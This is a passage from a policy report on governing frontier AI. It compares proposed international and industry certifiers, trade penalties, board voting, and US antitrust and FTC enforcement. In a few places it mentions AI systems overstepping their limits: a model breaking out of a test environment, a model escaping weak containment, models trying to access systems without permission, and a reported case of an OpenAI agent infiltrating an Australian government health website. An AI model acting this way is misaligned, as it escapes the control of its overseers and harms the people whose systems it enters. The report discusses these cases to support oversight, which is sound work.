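The IAIO would probably offer help before it withdrew a certificate. After ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, according to Trager and colleagues, its staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials on site, while France, Britain and Singapore provided courses. Suppose the IAIO offers Velmora the same kind of help and the government declines, because the developer is a large employer and has threatened to move abroad. The IAIO then withdraws the certificate.

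Other members' own laws now bar their companies from importing products whose supply chains include Velmoran AI. The body itself does not fine anyone. A firm in a certified neighbouring country that sells hospital software built on the Velmoran model has to replace the model or lose its customers in other member states. If members have also agreed to restrict exports, chip makers stop shipping to Velmora. Under the strictest version of the plan, a member that kept trading with Velmora would risk losing its own certificate.

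Velmora might complain that the ban breaks international trade law. Trager and colleagues think such bans are lawful in principle, because trade agreements let governments restrict goods to protect life, health or essential security, as long as the restriction is not arbitrary or disguised protectionism. They admit that it is debatable whether those agreements cover AI at all. One of the agreements relies heavily on international standards because governments are tempted to favour their own producers, so a ban based on a shared IAIO standard should be easier to defend than one based on the importing country's own standard.

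The punishment would also harm people who did nothing wrong. A small Velmoran company that tests its medical AI carefully would lose its foreign customers, just like every other Velmoran AI company. It could not ask the IAIO for its own certificate, and it might be unable to sue the organisation, since international organisations often have immunity from lawsuits. The scheme puts pressure on a government through collective punishment, so this harm is hard to avoid. Direct monitoring of firms could reduce it if members agreed to accept products from firms that passed, but that would weaken the pressure on Velmora to fix its regulator.

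### If the state that fails is the United States

The other members lose little by excluding Velmora. If they excluded the United States in the same way, they would have to ban products built on American models, which many of their own companies use. Some governments would presumably refuse, and the organisation would then have to either withdraw their certificates too or admit that the rule did not apply to powerful countries.

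Trager and colleagues see part of this danger. They warn that a key state's exit from the strict version of the scheme could start a cascade that reduced the scheme to the weaker version or ended it. They think only a few markets are large enough to start one.

The most serious problem for any state-run certifier with trade penalties is its dependence on the states that host the leading developers. This was much less of a problem in aviation because the United States, the country most able to undermine ICAO's standards, has been one of their main enforcers. Few countries could risk staying out of an AI certification scheme that included the United States. If it didn't join, the remaining members could still agree on common standards and certify one another, but they would have little influence over the companies that worry them most.

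### The board

Trager and colleagues leave the IAIO's legal form open, so a body that certifies states need not be intergovernmental. It could be a UN agency like ICAO, an independent non-profit like ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, or a public-private partnership. When they list the parts of the scheme, they describe the IAIO as an independent non-profit.

For the IAIO's board, they suggest a rule from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten states that the outgoing board considers most advanced in nuclear technology. The IAIO would likewise guarantee seats to the leading AI states, and the list would change as other countries caught up. Weighted voting and permanent seats would also give powerful states more influence. Consensus decisions look more equal, but in practice they would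 have the same effect.

Some such privilege is probably unavoidable, because the states with frontier developers can refuse to take part. But it damages legitimacy where legitimacy matters most, because the leading states could block a rule that would have protected people in a country with no AI industry from a model built elsewhere. Trager and colleagues would give such countries board seats too, which is fair, but the seats will help only if these countries can sometimes win a vote.

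Staffing raises a similar conflict. The board could elect the IAIO's staff for limited terms, with quotas for each region, which might reassure members that no single country controlled the audits. In the same report, however, the researchers cite evidence that a permanent secretariat independent of the members makes an organisation more credible and effective. An auditor elected by the board may hesitate to fail a country that sits on it.

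### Direct monitoring of firms

A state that asked the IAIO to monitor its developers would keep the power to punish them. Trager and colleagues expect this service to save small states the cost of building an agency, updating it as standards change and protecting it from cyberattacks. One team working for many countries would also gain more experience than inspectors working for a single country.

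Outsiders might also trust the result more. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared his agency's inspections to those of a lift company. A sign saying the owner of the house had inspected the lift himself would be less credible.

But the IAIO would then certify a state based partly on its own monitoring. If the monitors missed a dangerous practice, the certifying staff would have to report their own colleagues' failure. The plan's separation of monitoring and certification into different parts of the organisation helps, but an outside review of the monitors would help more.

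States could also require foreign firms to accept direct monitoring as a condition of trade. Trager and colleagues mention this option but warn that it would be controversial, because it extends one country's rules into another. It could also make the ordinary certificate less valuable, since few governments would work hard to earn one that did not get their companies into the markets they wanted.

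### Keeping secrets out of the standards

Even if IAIO staff never visit a developer, the people who write standards need to know what developers can do. If a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computation, the licensing threshold would miss dangerous models, but explaining why it had to be lowered could reveal the discovery to competitors and rival governments.

Trager and colleagues suggest copying what the IAEA did after the Persian Gulf War. When secret nuclear sites were discovered in Iraq, the agency decided to consider information from national intelligence services. To protect this information, it had staff sign confidentiality agreements, limited access to a few people, punished leaks and improved its security. Governments could also brief the director general in private. Two political scientists, one of them a co-author of the IAIO proposal, have argued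 that these precautions led governments to share more.

A state could also recommend a new threshold without explaining it. Other members would have to trust its judgment, and a rival might suspect that the threshold was meant to slow its own companies. Trager and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem. They expect leading states to withhold some information that would benefit the public, and to run some checks of their own outside the IAIO, as the United States does in aviation. They are probably right that useful standards are still possible. For example, a test of whether a model will give instructions for a terrorist attack need not reveal much about how its developer trained it.

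### The nuclear comparison

Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre compared the AI institution he proposed in September 2026 to the IAEA (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). The IAEA puts international inspectors inside facilities. When it detects a violation, it can refer the matter to the UN Security Council, and member states have sometimes responded with military action.

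An exact copy of the International Atomic Energy Agency would work badly for AI. As Trager and colleagues explain, inspections under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only what states without nuclear weapons declare. The AI equivalent would inspect countries without frontier developers and exempt those that have them. Referrals to the Security Council would be slow and political, and the Council could not act against the United States or China because each can veto its resolutions.

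The nuclear powers also had a clear common interest in stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons. The leading AI states' interests overlap less, but they do share an interest in preventing a global catastrophe and in keeping small groups from using dangerous models against them. An agreement limited to those dangers might attract both the United States and China.

Belfield calls his proposed International AI Agency an "IAEA for AI", but like the IAIO, it would certify how states regulate frontier AI. Under his plan, a state without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips, whereas the IAIO plan starts with a ban on AI products and treats chip restrictions as an optional addition. Belfield's penalty would let a country like Velmora keep selling its existing products abroad but make its next model harder to train.

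Belfield would also give his agency a dual mandate. It would develop safeguards and monitor compliance, but also promote research and share the benefits of AI, which would give countries without developers a reason to join. Trager and colleagues also want the benefits shared, but would leave this to a separate organisation.

Belfield would build the agency from existing parts. Government safety institutes would run evaluations and deepen their cooperation, and AI summits would develop the safeguards. The agency would then start to monitor compliance and try out audits and inspections of data centres. These inspections are closer to the nuclear model than the IAIO's audits of regulators are. The gradual approach seems sensible because each step would be useful even if the next one never came, but Belfield expects that building such institutions could take years or decades.

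The plan assumes that better models will continue to need much more computing power. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if that changed, for example because of better algorithms or new ways to spread training across many sites. A state that lost access to new chips could then carry on with the chips it already had. The IAIO's import ban would still have some effect, because it applies to products regardless of how much computing power went into them.

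### Do treaties like this work?

Trager and colleagues support their use of trade penalties with a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*. In that study, treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their economic and social aims.

This is encouraging for conditional market access, but governments often sign trade agreements because they expect to make money by keeping them. An AI safety agreement with a trade penalty would instead ask some governments to accept costs for their most successful companies, which would give them more reason to cheat. The study is more useful as a warning against an AI treaty with no penalty, which would need some special reason to succeed if most treaties fail.

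States can sometimes set up an international body quickly. In 1944, 52 governments negotiated the agreement that created ICAO in about a month, but the main powers' interests were fairly close, and on AI they are not. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think a few major players could begin with only partial agreement and let trade incentives draw in the rest. Aligned states would also trust one another with more information. But the states left out would be less likely to see the standards as legitimate or to follow them, especially if the founders were their commercial rivals.

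Political pressure on the audits would be hard to avoid. Auditors would rely heavily on judgement to decide how many inspectors are enough, or whether a regulator that never refused a licence was lax or had good applicants. The higher the trade penalty, the harder a government would try to influence the answer with favours or threats. Publishing the full findings along with the pass or fail result would at least let outsiders see whether auditors had treated similar countries alike.

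Expertise may be the hardest thing for a state-run body to acquire. Most people who know how to write standards for frontier models work for a small number of private organisations, and Trager and colleagues accept that any new body would have to draw on them. ICAO does this through technical panels that include industry experts. But if AI companies supplied most of the panel members, a certifier formally run by states could still use standards that the companies had written. A state-run body would need enough experts of its own to recognise self-serving advice from industry, and CAISSI's small budget suggests that governments do not always want to pay for them.

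### What governments have agreed to so far

In September 2026 Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal by national leaders. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The Dutch government published the text a day later, and Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) lists 21 countries besides the Commission.

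The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also call on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

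The leaders' appeal covers part of what the IAIO would do. It does not mention certificates or trade restrictions, and "enable verification" could mean anything from international inspectors to a shared set of tests. Meeting when a model crosses a threshold is a useful addition because it would give governments a reason to act before any treaty set out their obligations, but nobody has defined the thresholds. The appeal is not binding and does not create an agency (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

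The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the appeal at launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The published text does not explain why the United States and China stayed away. President Trump's general view was clear enough, since he had just promised not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. American and Chinese officials were meanwhile discussing their own channel for raising concerns about AI. The appeal has wide support across regions, which gives it some legitimacy, but without the two leading AI powers its signatories could not make the IAIO's penalties work.

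The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the appeal. elbalad.news' *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that he also welcomed the first thematic brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and invited outside experts, including some from frontier developers and safety institutes, to take part in its work. Such a panel can help governments agree on what is dangerous, and its findings could inform minimum standards, but checking whether developers follow those standards is a much bigger job.

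Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, disagrees with the leaders' approach because a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against computer attacks, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. This would be faster, but it would do little for countries outside those two markets, and it depends on the American government as heavily as the IAIO does. The European Union could still enforce its own rules while it negotiates, and a record of enforcement would make its promises to other countries more believable.

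A smaller group went further in Paris on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The other signatories are ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four from civil society. They all promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and create a shared public repository.

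The signatories also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This is close to the part of the IAIO plan in which national regulators supervise developers. The commitments omit the part in which an international body checks the regulators and other countries act on the result. The American government did not sign, so OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a principle in Paris that it had not endorsed.

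Three days later Britain, which had not joined the September appeal, signed a statement with Norway. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) commits the two countries to explore closer cooperation on testing and evaluation between AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, and to discuss making international rules more compatible. It creates no legal rights or obligations. Agreements like this could help institutes trust one another's tests, which Belfield's agency would need, but either government could ignore the results without losing anything.

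## Bodies run by companies and other non-state groups

Companies, campaigners and researchers can set up a certifier without waiting for governments to agree. It can be a multistakeholder body, such as the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), where companies share votes with groups that want different things. It can also be a self-regulatory organisation, where an industry makes rules for its own members. An example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers and which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken as the model for the authority they are planning. People often call both kinds "private" or "industry-led", which blurs the difference between them.

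### How the Forest Stewardship Council shares votes

Governments failed to agree on a forest treaty at the 1992 Earth Summit. The following year, environmental campaigners, timber companies and groups representing forest communities founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). It has since certified forests in dozens of countries, so a treaty isn't always necessary for an international standard.

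FSC members belong to one of three chambers. The environmental chamber consists mostly of conservation groups, the social chamber includes trade unions and Indigenous organisations, and the economic chamber includes forest owners, timber companies and retailers. Each chamber has a third of the voting power however many members it has, so recruiting more timber companies would not increase the economic chamber's share. Each chamber's votes are split equally between members from richer countries and members from poorer countries.

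An AI certifier that copied these chambers would have to choose a threshold for passing a motion. With a simple majority of all votes, two chambers could regularly overrule the third. With a two-thirds threshold, they could do so only if they were almost unanimous. If every chamber had to approve, developers could block any standard that would delay a release.

Many standards organisations have no chambers and decide by consensus, which protects minorities less than it seems to. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) gives the example of an organisation in which civil society groups make up 15% of participants. Even if most of those groups objected to a proposal, the organisation could declare consensus, provided nearly everyone else agreed and had made a real effort to resolve the objections. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each category of participants,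 which is close to giving every chamber a veto.

Deciding who belongs in which chamber would also be harder than in forestry, where a timber company and a conservation group are easy to tell apart. Many independent experts on frontier models used to work for a developer, receive money from one or hope to be hired by one. A chamber of technical experts could therefore give developers extra votes unless members had to disclose such ties and those with the most serious conflicts of interest could not vote.

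### Did forest certification change forestry?

The evidence on FSC certification is mixed. In *Does Eco-Certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (2018), Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter compared certified and uncertified forests in Mexico and could not show that certification reduced deforestation. In *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (2024), Zwerts and colleagues used 1.3 million camera-trap photographs from 14 logging concessions in western equatorial Africa and recorded more mammals in the certified ones. The difference was largest for animals over 10 kilograms and for endangered species such as forest elephants.

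Both findings can be right, because a logging company can control hunting on its roads without changing how much forest disappears. But companies choose whether to apply for a certificate, so those that apply may already have been more careful. An AI certifier would have the same problem. If the most cautious developers joined first, their good record would be weak evidence of what certification had achieved.

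Forest owners in Europe set up a rival to the FSC in 1999, now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, which gives landowners more influence and covers more forest. Greenpeace International, which had helped to found the FSC, left in 2018 because it no longer trusted the label to protect forests. A multistakeholder certifier can therefore lose companies that find it too strict and campaigners who find it too weak, and if enough of either leave, equal voting power does little to balance their interests.

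### The case for voluntary standards as a second-best choice

Mueller and Yoo, legal researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, argue that private standards should be compared with government regulation as it really works. They do not claim that private standards are ideal. An ideal system would be democratically accountable, expert, quick and cheap to enforce, but no real institution has all these qualities, partly because they conflict. Procedures that make a body accountable take time, and the people who know most about a technology often have a financial interest in it.

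Supporters of non-state bodies favour voluntary standards that companies, civil society and technical experts develop together in open organisations. Several organisations could write competing standards, and developers and their customers would choose among them. Government would enforce promises, police anticompetitive behaviour and keep the threat of regulation in reserve.

Expertise is a large part of their case. New AI PhDs can earn as much as $800,000 a year in the private sector, which few regulators could match. People who build the systems also see changes earlier. European officials spent more than a year drafting the AI Act assuming that each AI system would have a particular use, then had to rework it after ChatGPT became popular. Mueller and Yoo think companies would be much less likely to be surprised by their own products.

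Another argument for non-state bodies is that they allow trial and error. In the late 1980s, governments backed an elaborate set of networking standards that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had planned in advance. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a looser group of engineers, approved standards only after seeing working versions. Its protocols won and still run the internet. If governments had made the ISO standards compulsory, they could have locked everyone into the worse design.

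Private standards are also easier to apply across borders than laws are. A company in Kenya can adopt a published standard without its government signing anything, and a developer can build one product for many countries. Mueller and Yoo doubt that governments could agree on common AI rules as quickly, because international talks on privacy and data flows have repeatedly stalled.

### A technology that only a few firms understand

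The argument about expertise is even stronger for frontier AI than for AI in general. Several others are weaker, because Mueller and Yoo are writing about the whole AI industry, including hospitals, carmakers and small firms that use AI tools. They argue that a government could not afford to supervise so many different users, but a regulator of frontier developers would watch only a handful of companies.

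Competition between standards also works best when the people choosing a standard feel the effects of a bad choice. Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth for connecting devices to local networks because it had better range and speed, which users could notice. But a customer choosing between two AI models cannot see which developer has the better plan for stopping a dangerous training run, and most of the harm from a bad plan could fall on people who are not customers. Mueller and Yoo recognise this problem for anti-discrimination standards, which may cost a company money without immediate benefit.

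One reply to the fear of a race to the bottom is that, if companies moved to a more lenient organisation, civil society groups and academics could stay behind and write a stricter standard. Companies that rejected it would risk public anger and, eventually, regulation. But the forestry case shows that rival standards can coexist for decades and that a weaker one can do well. Campaigners writing a stricter AI standard would also need to test frontier models thoroughly, and developers control who can do so.

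Mueller and Yoo also expect companies to restrain one another, because chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and firms that build on their models have different interests. This seems optimistic for frontier AI. Google designs chips, runs a cloud business and develops frontier models, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in developers that use their data centres. These companies disagree mostly about who makes the money, and all would profit from a standard that let models reach customers sooner.

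Trial and error also has different consequences here. A failed networking standard wastes time and money, but if a model escapes because a developer's containment standard was too weak, other people bear part of the harm. Writing every rule now would be a poor solution, because premature standards can give false reassurance, as Mueller and Yoo warn. A standards body could instead adopt provisional tests, publish their weaknesses and set a date for replacing the tests.

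### How companies capture a rule-maker

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A rule that costs a few companies a great deal gives each of them a strong reason to fight it, while its benefits are spread across millions of people, most of whom will never contact a regulator. Over time, the industry can obtain favorable rules without bribery.

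Companies can also capture a body because they know more than its other members. Suppose a developer's engineer proposes that a model should pass a safety test if nine in ten of its hacking attempts fail. The other committee members may not know that the developer's customers will routinely let the model try a hundred times, which would make the standard useless even if the engineer never lied.

Mueller and Yoo reply that governments suffer from capture too. They cite a study of the US Environmental Protection Agency in which industry groups had 170 times as many informal communications with the agency as public interest groups did. This is good evidence that moving a decision to government does not free it from industry pressure. But contact is not the same as influence, and the agency's officials made the final decision, whereas companies in a self-regulatory organisation can both argue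 for a decision and vote on it.

Governments can also covertly influence private standards bodies. In a leadership election at 3GPP, which sets mobile phone standards, representatives of Chinese companies were expected to record proof that they had voted for a candidate from Huawei, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Mueller and Yoo. An AI standards body with American and Chinese members should expect similar pressure from both governments, so secret ballots would be a sensible precaution.

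Publishing drafts, votes and conflicts of interest would make capture easier to detect. Mueller and Yoo also recommend stipends and technical help for poorly funded groups, which could narrow the gap between companies with full-time standards staff and campaigners with only a few hours to spare. A small levy on developers could pay for this, provided they did not choose who received the money. Campaigners would still need access to models, because even paid experts can contribute little to setting a pass mark if they have never tested a model.

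### How FINRA regulates brokers

FINRA is a private non-profit funded largely by the firms it regulates. It writes rules for brokers, sets qualification exams, inspects firms and can fine, suspend or expel them for misconduct. Almost every American brokerage that deals with the public has to be a member, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its new rules. A broker who loses a disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The government therefore has far more control than the term "self-regulation" suggests. FINRA provides much of the staff and day-to-day work, but its power to exclude a firm comes from federal law.

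Even with this supervision, FINRA can miss serious misconduct. Neither FINRA nor the SEC stopped Bernard Madoff's fraud before it collapsed in 2008. Madoff ran a brokerage that FINRA regulated, but he carried out the fraud through an investment advisory business largely outside FINRA's authority. An AI body that examined only released models would have a similar gap, because developers use their newest models internally before releasing them.

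FINRA is also a national body that regulates many firms doing similar work under detailed laws. Its inspectors can recognise an unusual account by comparing thousands of brokers. An AI authority would have very few developers to compare, and its members might disagree about what safe practice is, so FINRA's legal structure transfers to AI better than its methods do.

### The authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning

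OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported, citing such sources, that the companies had begun talking before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing.

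The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later reported that the companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, repeated the main points but noted that The Next Web had not verified them. These accounts describe the plan as it stood in late September, and as of early December SAFA should still be considered a plan.

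SAFA would set guidelines for reporting safety incidents and support outside organisations that test models before release, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which also draws on The Information's sources. It would set qualifications for independent auditors and specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. SAFA would therefore write standards and do part of an accreditor's job. If it also tested auditors' competence, it would fill a gap left by California's registry.

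The working group was still debating whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the US government's testing centre was then called, had too few resources to do all the testing. That concern is reasonable, given CAISI's small budget. But if SAFA tested models as well as supervising outside auditors, it would be competing with the organisations it supervised. It would also face an awkward choice if an auditor found a danger its own staff had missed.

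The planned authority differs from FINRA in the features that give FINRA most of its power.

| | FINRA | Planned SAFA |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokers that deal with the public | Undecided |
| Approval of rules | A federal agency approves most new rules | No government role in the current plan |
| Examinations | FINRA's own staff | Outside testers, possibly also SAFA staff |
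| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |

Stan reported that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. In a more detailed Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to find agreement within the industry before the government became involved. All of this also rests on unnamed sources.

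If the account is accurate, it counts against the suspicion that the three companies designed SAFA to avoid government supervision. They may still find the arrangement convenient. Some company representatives hope for a relationship with the government later, but by then SAFA would have its own rules and staff, and the companies would have more to lose from a strict supervisor.

### Who gets left out

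SAFA would decide which models count as frontier models and need evaluation. 李 reports that the working group did not expect to include Meta and many open-model developers in the first round, although SAFA's standards could apply to them if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA will make it harder for competitors, especially open-model developers, to help write standards they may later have to meet.

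This fear is reasonable because a standard can favour closed models without mentioning open ones. For example, it might require a developer to monitor customers' requests and withdraw a model after a serious incident, which is possible when the model runs on the developer's own servers. A developer that lets people download its model can do neither, so large customers that insist on certified suppliers would stop considering it.

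The requirement might still be right. If a model could help an amateur carry out a serious attack, being unable to withdraw it would be dangerous, and exempting open models would make the standard pointless. Open-model developers should have votes and access to the evidence, and SAFA should accept other safeguards that reduce the same risk. If no such safeguard exists, protecting competition is a poor reason to certify the model.

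Small closed developers may not be able to afford a long audit, which a large company easily could. Mueller and Yoo warn that big firms can use standards to raise smaller rivals' costs. Applying the strictest requirements only to models with dangerous capabilities would help, as would letting small developers share testing facilities. The companies that benefit from their rivals' higher costs should not decide alone which capabilities count as dangerous.

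SAFA's founders already have a joint organisation in the Frontier Model Forum, which was founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft and identifies good safety practices for advanced models. According to 李, SAFA would have more power to carry out its decisions and could take part directly in testing. Someone who had been involved in the Forum's work doubted that another body would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create institutions to answer public concern. Outsiders will be able to judge SAFA partly by whether it ever publishes a finding that a founder wanted to keep private.

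### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord's four layers of control come from corporate auditing.

In the first layer, a company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping with biological or chemical weapons, and for attempts to access systems without permission. An internal team then checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find. An outside auditor or evaluator makes a separate assessment. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board reviews the internal and external reports and makes sure somebody acts on them.

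This structure makes sense for a company that wants to catch its own mistakes. If a model broke out of a test environment, for example, the monitoring system should raise an alarm, the internal team should ask why containment failed, and the auditor should check the fix. A manager who wanted to hide the incident would have to get past several groups.

However, the accord lacks most of what certification requires. It has no detailed technical standard for auditors to apply, no list of approved auditors and no certificate that a company can lose. It assigns no agency to supervise compliance and sets no penalties. A company could satisfy the third layer by hiring an evaluator for a narrow review, and outsiders could not compare the result with another company's audit.

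The accord is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told reporters that it was "no substitute for hard law". Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* says the commitments do not seem to go much beyond what leading developers had already promised. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had said they would give embedded outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

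Meta's and Nvidia's signatures still matter because their chief executives had reportedly helped stop the earlier plan for a supervised body. Their agreement suggests that the industry can accept outside audits in principle, though probably because the accord left the difficult details open. The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The accord allows that government may later turn the four layers into law.

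### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce the promises?

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the accord has more force than it appears to because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against American companies that deceive the public. If a developer publicly promises to have an outside auditor assess its controls and then secretly skips the audit, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive. Mueller and Yoo make a similar argument about private standards and note that the agency has already brought cases against firms that misrepresented what their AI products could do.

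FTC enforcement could work well for clear promises. A statement that an accredited auditor tested a named model before release is either true or false. A promise of "robust" controls is much harder to enforce, since the company can argue that its controls were robust by the standards of the time. The FTC also cannot punish a developer for breaking a promise it never made, so lawyers may advise companies to promise less.

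The Cato Institute sees an advantage in letting developers choose auditors who have no government licence, because this avoids the problems of state licensing. But it also makes it easier for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor, and a company that hires one has still kept its promise. Detailed standards from a body such as SAFA would help by turning vague commitments into statements the FTC could check. People outside the United States would still depend on an American agency to take up their case.

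### Competition law

When the leading developers meet to agree on safety rules, they may also agree to compete less. A promise to delay dangerous models could protect the public, but it could also let the developers avoid the expense of improving their products. Courts may struggle to distinguish a safety agreement from an agreement to limit competition, especially if the companies do not publish what they discussed.

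The Center for AI Safety reports that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and slow their improvement. Amodei has said that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for companies to discuss pacing AI development. The Center for AI Safety thinks the accord's provision for regular meetings could be its most important part if it works as such a waiver. But the accord isn't a law, and companies would take a considerable risk by relying on it.

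Common tests and incident reports should be easier to defend against antitrust claims than an agreement on release dates, because each company can still decide how fast to build a model that passes. Public supervision would help with the harder cases. American courts have sometimes protected conduct from antitrust claims when the SEC closely supervised it, but SAFA would have no federal supervisor and so would lack that protection. Open meetings and published reasons would at least give judges some evidence that SAFA adopted a rule for safety reasons.

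### Acting without a public mandate

The public does not elect the leaders of a private standards body, and weak rules may harm people who never agreed to them. Supporters can fairly reply that the alternative is often no rule at all. A private body can begin work while legislatures argue, and any public authority can later adopt, change or reject its standards. These are good reasons to let private bodies write tests and publish findings, but much weaker reasons to let them decide which companies may operate.

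American law has limited FINRA for a similar reason. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. If the law required a private body's certificate to sell an AI model, that body's decisions would probably need some public review too. A voluntary certificate would raise fewer legal problems but have less effect on a developer that ignored it.

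Voluntary standards therefore depend heavily on the threat of law, as Mueller and Yoo accept. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that, by late November, congressional proposals for audits, incident reports and evaluations before release had not become law. The November elections made action more likely. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* expects that an AI bill could win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But the president opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. For the next two years, the threat of federal law is probably strongest for modest, bipartisan measures.

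Developers also face pressure from abroad. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that on 10 November the Australian government announced plans for mandatory frontier AI standards, independent evaluations and a regulator that could impose significant penalties. On the same day, the government published a review of an incident in which an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government health website. The plan does not yet have draft legislation or a start date. If it becomes law, Australia could accept audits that follow SAFA's standards and require further tests where those audits are inadequate. SAFA could supply some of the expertise, but Australia would decide whether a developer had met its legal duties.

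## Hybrid bodies and the division of votes

A government can bar a developer from its market, and the developer's engineers know how its models behave. Several proposals would bring governments and developers into one system, usually with researchers and campaigners. These groups could all vote on a single board, states could keep the final decision but let others write the text, or separate organisations could each do part of the work and recognise one another's results.

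### Governments, employers and workers

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency that sets standards for working conditions, has divided its votes between states and private groups since 1919. Each member state sends four delegates to the annual conference, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. They vote individually, so a worker delegate can vote against their own government.

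A new convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If everyone votes, governments have half the votes and need some support from employers or workers to pass one. Employers have only a quarter, so they can't block a convention without other delegates' support. The 56-member governing body uses the same proportions. Ten of its 28 government seats belong to states of "chief industrial importance", much as the atomic energy agency reserves seats for the most advanced nuclear states.

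A convention that wins the vote binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments must put it before their national authorities, usually parliament, but they can decline to ratify it. The United States holds one of the ten reserved seats and has ratified only two of the ten conventions that the ILO calls fundamental. In 1996, the conference adopted a convention on people who work from home although the employers' group would not support it, and only a dozen or so countries have ratified it since. Employers' opposition is probably only one of the reasons.

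This division of votes is harder to copy for frontier AI than for employment. Every country has employers, and a national federation may represent thousands of them. The leading AI developers are few and concentrated in two countries, so one company could hold a large part of its group's vote. Trade unions also have members who can vote their leaders out, while campaign groups that want to represent people affected by AI often have no such members.

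### One board for everyone

Judit Bayer, a law researcher at Budapest Business School, wants states, companies, researchers and civil society to share one organisation. Bayer called it the Global AI Treaty Organisation in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (2025) and renamed it the International AI Governance Organisation (IAIGO) in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (2026).

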